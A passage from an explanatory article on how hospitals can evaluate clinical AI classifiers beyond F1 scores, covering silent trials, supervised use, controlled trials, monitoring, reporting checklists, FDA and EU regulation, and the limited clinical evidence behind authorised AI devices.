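Finding out which of the 8,920 unflagged patients had the condition takes the most work. A doctor who reviewed a random 1,000 of their charts would expect to find about one missed case. Finding none would still be compatible with 27 missed cases among all the unflagged patients, which would put the sensitivity at 77%. It therefore helps to use records that are a year or two old and look for later diagnoses as well, although this also misses patients who were never diagnosed.

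Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, propose a fixed rule for deciding, from a local test, whether a hospital can accept some AI diagnoses without review. Their system, a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers, gathers a patient's history and test results and proposes a diagnosis. The hospital wants to accept the better-supported half of these diagnoses automatically. It first tries the system on a set of local cases and calculates a lower confidence limit for the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct. If that limit is at least 95%, the hospital switches on automatic acceptance. If not, the system runs each case five times and checks whether the runs agree. If the result still falls short, clinicians review everything.

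The rule is strict because it uses the lower limit. A system that got 98 out of 100 accepted cases right would fail, because its lower limit is about 94%. On 551 acute cases, the accepted half had about three errors in 275 cases, which passes. On a mixed set from many specialties, where the small model got only 48% of diagnoses right, every case went to clinicians under the rule. All the cases came from existing records or benchmarks, so a rule like this can be used to decide whether a system is ready for a silent trial, but it can't replace the trial.

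### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the finished model on live data to make a prediction for each patient as they arrive. Clinicians don't see the predictions, so care continues as usual. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Great Ormond Street Hospital tested its length-of-stay model this way.

A silent trial tests the whole system around the model. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) point out that a test on past records can't show whether the software can identify the right patients in real time, get their data, run reliably and return a result while it is still useful. Their software runs silent trials in pathology departments. At set intervals it searches the laboratory's system for new cases and sends each microscope slide to the model only once, even if several searches find it. It records every result and failure, and later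 adds outside information, such as a laboratory result. Three institutions have used it to test EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary slide whether a tumour has an EGFR mutation.

The log of failures is as important as the predictions because F1 leaves out patients who got no result, such as those in Thailand whose eye photographs the software rejected.

For the invented classifier, a six-month silent trial would cover 5,000 patients, about 50 of them with the condition. If it performs as before, it will flag 45 of the 50 and 495 others, about 21 flags a week. The hospital should also check when each flag arrived. Suppose that for 30 of the 45, the doctor had already ordered the diagnostic test. Those late flags don't lower the classifier's F1, but it gave useful warning for only 15 patients. That is 33 false alarms per useful flag, well over the limit of 19, so the hospital should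 end the project or send the classifier back to its developers.

Nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether clinicians would believe the flags, whether they would start ignoring them after a month, or whether earlier treatment helps. It also doesn't measure the harm of false alarms, since none of the 495 wrongly flagged people has a follow-up test. But it is often the last chance to measure the model's accuracy without its output influencing the results.

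The labels still come from ordinary care, so they can be wrong. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model that reads kidney ultrasounds and predicts which swollen kidneys have a blockage. The researchers counted a blockage as present if the patient had surgery, but they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. As with sepsis, the labels also miss patients whose condition doctors overlooked. Having an independent clinician examine some of the flagged cases reduces this problem, but the clinician may discover something urgent that the patient's own doctors missed. The plan should therefore specify who will tell those doctors.

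Silent trials are still uncommon. According to Campanella and colleagues, a 2026 scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 of them in 16 countries. Campanella and colleagues know of only one that tested a model on routinely stained tissue slides, their own trial of EAGLE.

The label "silent trial" also covers very different studies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that a review led by the university's researchers found huge variations in how teams ran the trials and what they measured. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor what its silent trial measured and how many cases of the disease it included. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap. Their project, CANAIRI, is writing guidance for silent trials,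 and its lead told the eye-care magazine mivision that she would like the trials to become mandatory.

In the United States, a hospital's ethics board usually reviews such a study first. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says the board must decide whether the system is legally a medical device and should expect checks for bias across patient groups. Before anyone uses the output, the team should document how the model handles difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

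### When the model is not the main obstacle

Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe free software that connects AI models to a hospital's image archive. Six Canadian hospitals have installed it. They conclude that hospitals mostly lacked the infrastructure to run, monitor and correct models, and that model performance was rarely the limiting factor.

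At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models automatically read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Over about six and a half weeks in the summer of 2026, they received 607 jobs and completed 515. All 92 failures happened because the archive had sent a study without the kind of images the model needed. Over six months, the number of procedures in which clinicians looked at a model's result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month. The models handled more than 250 studies a month, so clinicians were probably ignoring more than half of the results.

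Other problems appeared only when the team inspected each model before release. Some heart ultrasound models lacked files they needed to run, and the description of another model named the wrong type of scan. Different versions of one common software library also processed images differently, which changed the models' predictions. A published F1 therefore describes one copy of a model with its surrounding software. The team now ships each model with ten reference examinations, and the hospital checks that its installed copy produces the same predictions as the original. Any hospital can make this check in a day.

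Judging by the team's own figures, performance still mattered. Clinicians rated 638 results and disapproved of 140, and in 74 of those they complained that the model had missed something or measured it wrongly. One model, DeepRV, looks for weakness of the right side of the heart, and 28% of its positive results were correct. In heart attacks caused by a blockage of the right coronary artery, which normally supplies that side of the heart, its AUROC was only 0.55, close to guessing. The team recommends using DeepRV to rule weakness out, since 96% of its negative results were correct.

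Kadoury and colleagues also built the platform, so they have a reason to stress infrastructure. Four of the six hospitals were using it mainly on past images, and the team reports no patient outcomes. The models that reached live use had already passed accuracy tests, so it isn't surprising that the next obstacles were practical. For a model whose only evidence is a high F1 score on a balanced test set, performance may well be the first obstacle.

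### Supervised use and controlled trials

The next step is to let a few clinicians see the output, with someone checking every decision before anything irreversible happens. If the clinic tried the invented classifier on all its patients for 12 weeks, staff would see about 250 flags, about 21 of them correct. That is too few to measure accuracy again, but enough to learn how many flags staff open, how long each takes and what happens to the people flagged by mistake.

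This stage should involve the people who will use the model routinely, since the benefit depends on who uses it. In a study of DeepRV, the model's help raised cardiologists' accuracy from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' accuracy from 43.5% to 64.0%. A hospital that tested a model with trainees and then gave it to specialists could see a smaller benefit than it expected.

A controlled trial is worth running when a model's errors can do serious harm, such as when its flags lead to surgery or strong drugs, when it replaces a human reader, or when doctors use it to withhold treatment. For rare conditions, these trials have to be very large. Suppose doctors diagnose 40% of cases late and the classifier would reduce this to 30%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement needs about 350 cases in each group, or roughly 70,000 patients in total at 1% prevalence.

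A hospital group that already plans to install the model one clinic at a time can run a trial much more cheaply by choosing the order of the clinics at random. The clinics still waiting serve as a comparison group.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, suggest prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. If 1% of patients have the condition, studies of those minimum sizes would include about 5 and 20 cases respectively, so a minimum number of cases would be a better rule.

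### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once a model is in use, its accuracy figures become hard to interpret because clinicians respond to its output. The weekly number of flags is easier to interpret. The clinic expects about 21, so more than 35 or fewer than eight would rarely happen by chance, and staff should look for a cause in either case. The hospital can also track how many patients get no result and how many flags staff act on, and have an expert review a random sample of charts every few months.

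A withdrawal rule needs a limit, a person with the authority to switch the model off, and a plan for what happens next. On the PACS-AI platform, a model whose performance falls past the limit goes back to silent testing, and the hospital removes that version if the team can't solve the problem. Silent testing is a sensible default because the hospital keeps collecting evidence while clinicians no longer see the output. A new version from the vendor should also go through the reference cases and a short silent period.

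Clinicians' ratings are useful for finding faults but don't measure accuracy. In Montreal, clinicians rated 15% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues say they reviewed flagged and disputed cases more often than others. The 78% approval rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of correct results.

### What reporting guidelines require

Several international groups have written checklists of what studies of medical AI should report. None of the checklists sets a score that a model must reach.

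TRIPOD+AI (2024) asks researchers who develop or test prediction models to list their performance measures and explain the choice. It gives discrimination (how well the model separates patients), calibration and clinical utility as examples. A paper that reports only F1 would fall short of that guidance. Researchers who rebalanced their data also have to say why, and whether they corrected the predicted risks afterwards.

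STARD-AI (2025) is a checklist for studies that compare a test's results with a reference standard. It extends STARD, an older checklist that covers whether patients were enrolled consecutively, how severe their disease was and what conditions the people without it had instead. STARD also includes a table of the test's results against the reference standard, from which a reader can calculate the accuracy measures. Both checklists focus mainly on accuracy rather than calibration or clinical utility.

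DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to the first small studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. It covers how the users differed, how often they agreed with the system, what errors occurred and whether those errors could have harmed anyone. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to name the software version, say how they handled poor or missing input data, describe how people worked with the output and analyse the errors. A trial measures clinical effects directly, so it can show benefit without a calibration plot, though a plot may help explain a failure.

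Researchers often don't follow these checklists. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* reviewed 19 prospective studies, eight of them randomised, and found that none fully met TRIPOD+AI. Researchers also often omit the software version. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 131 studies of eye-image software already on the market, and only 27% reported which version they had tested. A hospital reading the others can't tell whether the results apply to the product it would buy.

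### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices by three main routes. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another 40 used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only 21 had premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

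Manufacturers can usually show that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one without a new clinical trial. The earlier device may itself have had little testing, and some AI devices trace back to products that contained no AI. Since December 2024, final FDA guidance has also let manufacturers describe planned model changes in advance and make them later without a new submission.

Some clinical software needs no authorisation. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and is now more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation. A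 leukaemia detector that reads photographs of blood is a device under this law. A language model that shows a doctor the relevant sentences from a patient's notes may not be, in which case the hospital might be the only organisation that checks it.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires medical software to have a CE mark. A device's class depends on the harm a wrong output could do, and an independent organisation called a notified body reviews most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers must provide a clinical evaluation, but it need not include a randomised trial. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and that regulators give too little guidance on suitable methods.

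The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. As of late 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### How much evidence authorised devices have

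Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials linked to the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review 1,227 summaries, after checking the model's answers against those of human readers.

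| Source | Devices | With prospective evidence | With randomised evidence | With patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 53 (7.7%) | 6 (0.9%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227, to July 2025 | About 10% | Not counted | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | 34 (2.5%) linked to a registered trial | Not counted | 3 (0.2%) |

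The figures differ because a manufacturer can collect prospective data without registering a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links on FDA pages, so they probably missed some, and they counted four of the 34 registered studies as retrospective. Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries describing prospective tests, which are run on patients as they arrive, stayed at around 10% from 1995 to 2025, while the share describing tests at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%.

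Not every device on the list needs a trial with patient outcomes. Alshahrani found that a quarter of the entries were for imaging equipment, such as CT and ultrasound scanners, with built-in AI functions. Software that removes noise from an image does not need a survival trial. But many other devices detect disease, and their summaries often give a hospital too little information to start its own assessment. Lin and colleagues found that 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity, 22% reported specificity and 6% reported PPV.

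Clinically validated devices seem to be recalled less often. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Unvalidated devices may differ from validated ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls.

In academic research, too, fewer studies meet each stronger standard of evidence. A 2026 review in the *Journal of Clinical Medicine* covers 270 studies of AI in eye care. Yesil (2026), in *Ophthalmic AI Fails the Clinical Trial Test*, reports that 130 of them claimed external validation and 95 used clinical, geographic, prospective or real-world data. Only 49 compared the model with clinicians. Yesil calls those comparisons clinical trials, but the number of true trials is probably lower, because researchers can compare a model with doctors by showing both the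 same old photographs.

### Speed

Developers object that models change faster than trials can test them. A trial may take three years, and by then the vendor has replaced the version being tested. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, accept that this is an obstacle.

The objection applies mainly to the controlled trial. The recalculation takes an afternoon and the reference cases take a day, and a hospital that has labelled its local records once can run each new version on them. Fast tests can also find serious faults. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for consumers, in January 2026, and it reached millions of users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave the service 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including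 diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service may have improved since, which researchers can check by putting the same 960 questions to each new version.

A quick test like this can give a good reason to hold a product back, but passing it isn't enough to justify using it. The cases were written descriptions, and the Oxford-led study described earlier found that people using language models did much worse than the models did alone. Even if a newer version got all 960 answers right, the result would not show what real patients would tell it or whether they would follow its advice.

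The results of a slow trial can also apply to later versions of the model. The British chest X-ray trial found that patients still waited for scans after a faster report, and a more accurate model would not have shortened that wait. Similarly, if a trial shows that acting on a model's flags helps patients, that result can reasonably extend to a new version that does at least as well in a silent trial, provided staff use both versions in the same way. A version that starts to recommend treatments, or that removes a human reader, needs a new trial.

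### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms patients if the model works. In the earlier example, which traced the steps from a flag to successful treatment, the invented classifier benefits nine people a year, so four or five people would miss that benefit during a six-month silent trial. This is a strong argument against making every model pass every step.

The strength of the case for waiting for more evidence depends on what follows a flag. If staff follow up false alarms as often as correct flags, about 400 people a year have unnecessary follow-up. If the follow-up is a blood test that seriously harms almost nobody, waiting does more harm than good once the easier checks look favourable. If it is an operation with serious complications in one patient out of 40, operating on false alarms injures about ten people a year, while the classifier helps nine. The hospital can do this calculation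 before deciding how much evidence to demand, and will usually find that waiting is worthwhile when the follow-up is risky.

### Uses for which F1 may be enough

Some uses put patients at so little risk that a good F1 score on representative records is a reasonable basis for starting to use a classifier. Suppose a nurse has to read all 10,000 of the clinic's charts to find patients for a follow-up programme, which takes about 333 hours at two minutes each. If the classifier puts its flagged charts on top, the nurse finds 90 of the 100 patients in the first 36 hours and the other ten later. The classifier's mistakes change only the order of reading. A team choosing between two classifiers for this job could compare their F1 scores and accept the small risk of picking the slightly worse one.

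Similar uses include finding candidate records for a research register when a person confirms each one, and marking drug names in notes to make the notes easier to search. For each use, the team should calculate F1 on a random sample of the records the program will handle. The classifier would have an F1 of only 0.15 on such a sample, but it would still save the nurse a lot of time.

The risk is low only if the nurse reads every chart. If the programme fills up after the flagged charts, or a manager decides that the rest aren't worth the hours, the sorting tool becomes a screening test that misses ten patients. The same happens more gradually if readers trust the order and skim the charts at the bottom. A hospital that deploys the tool on F1 alone should periodically check how many unflagged charts people still read and, when that number falls, ask for the evidence that a screening test needs.
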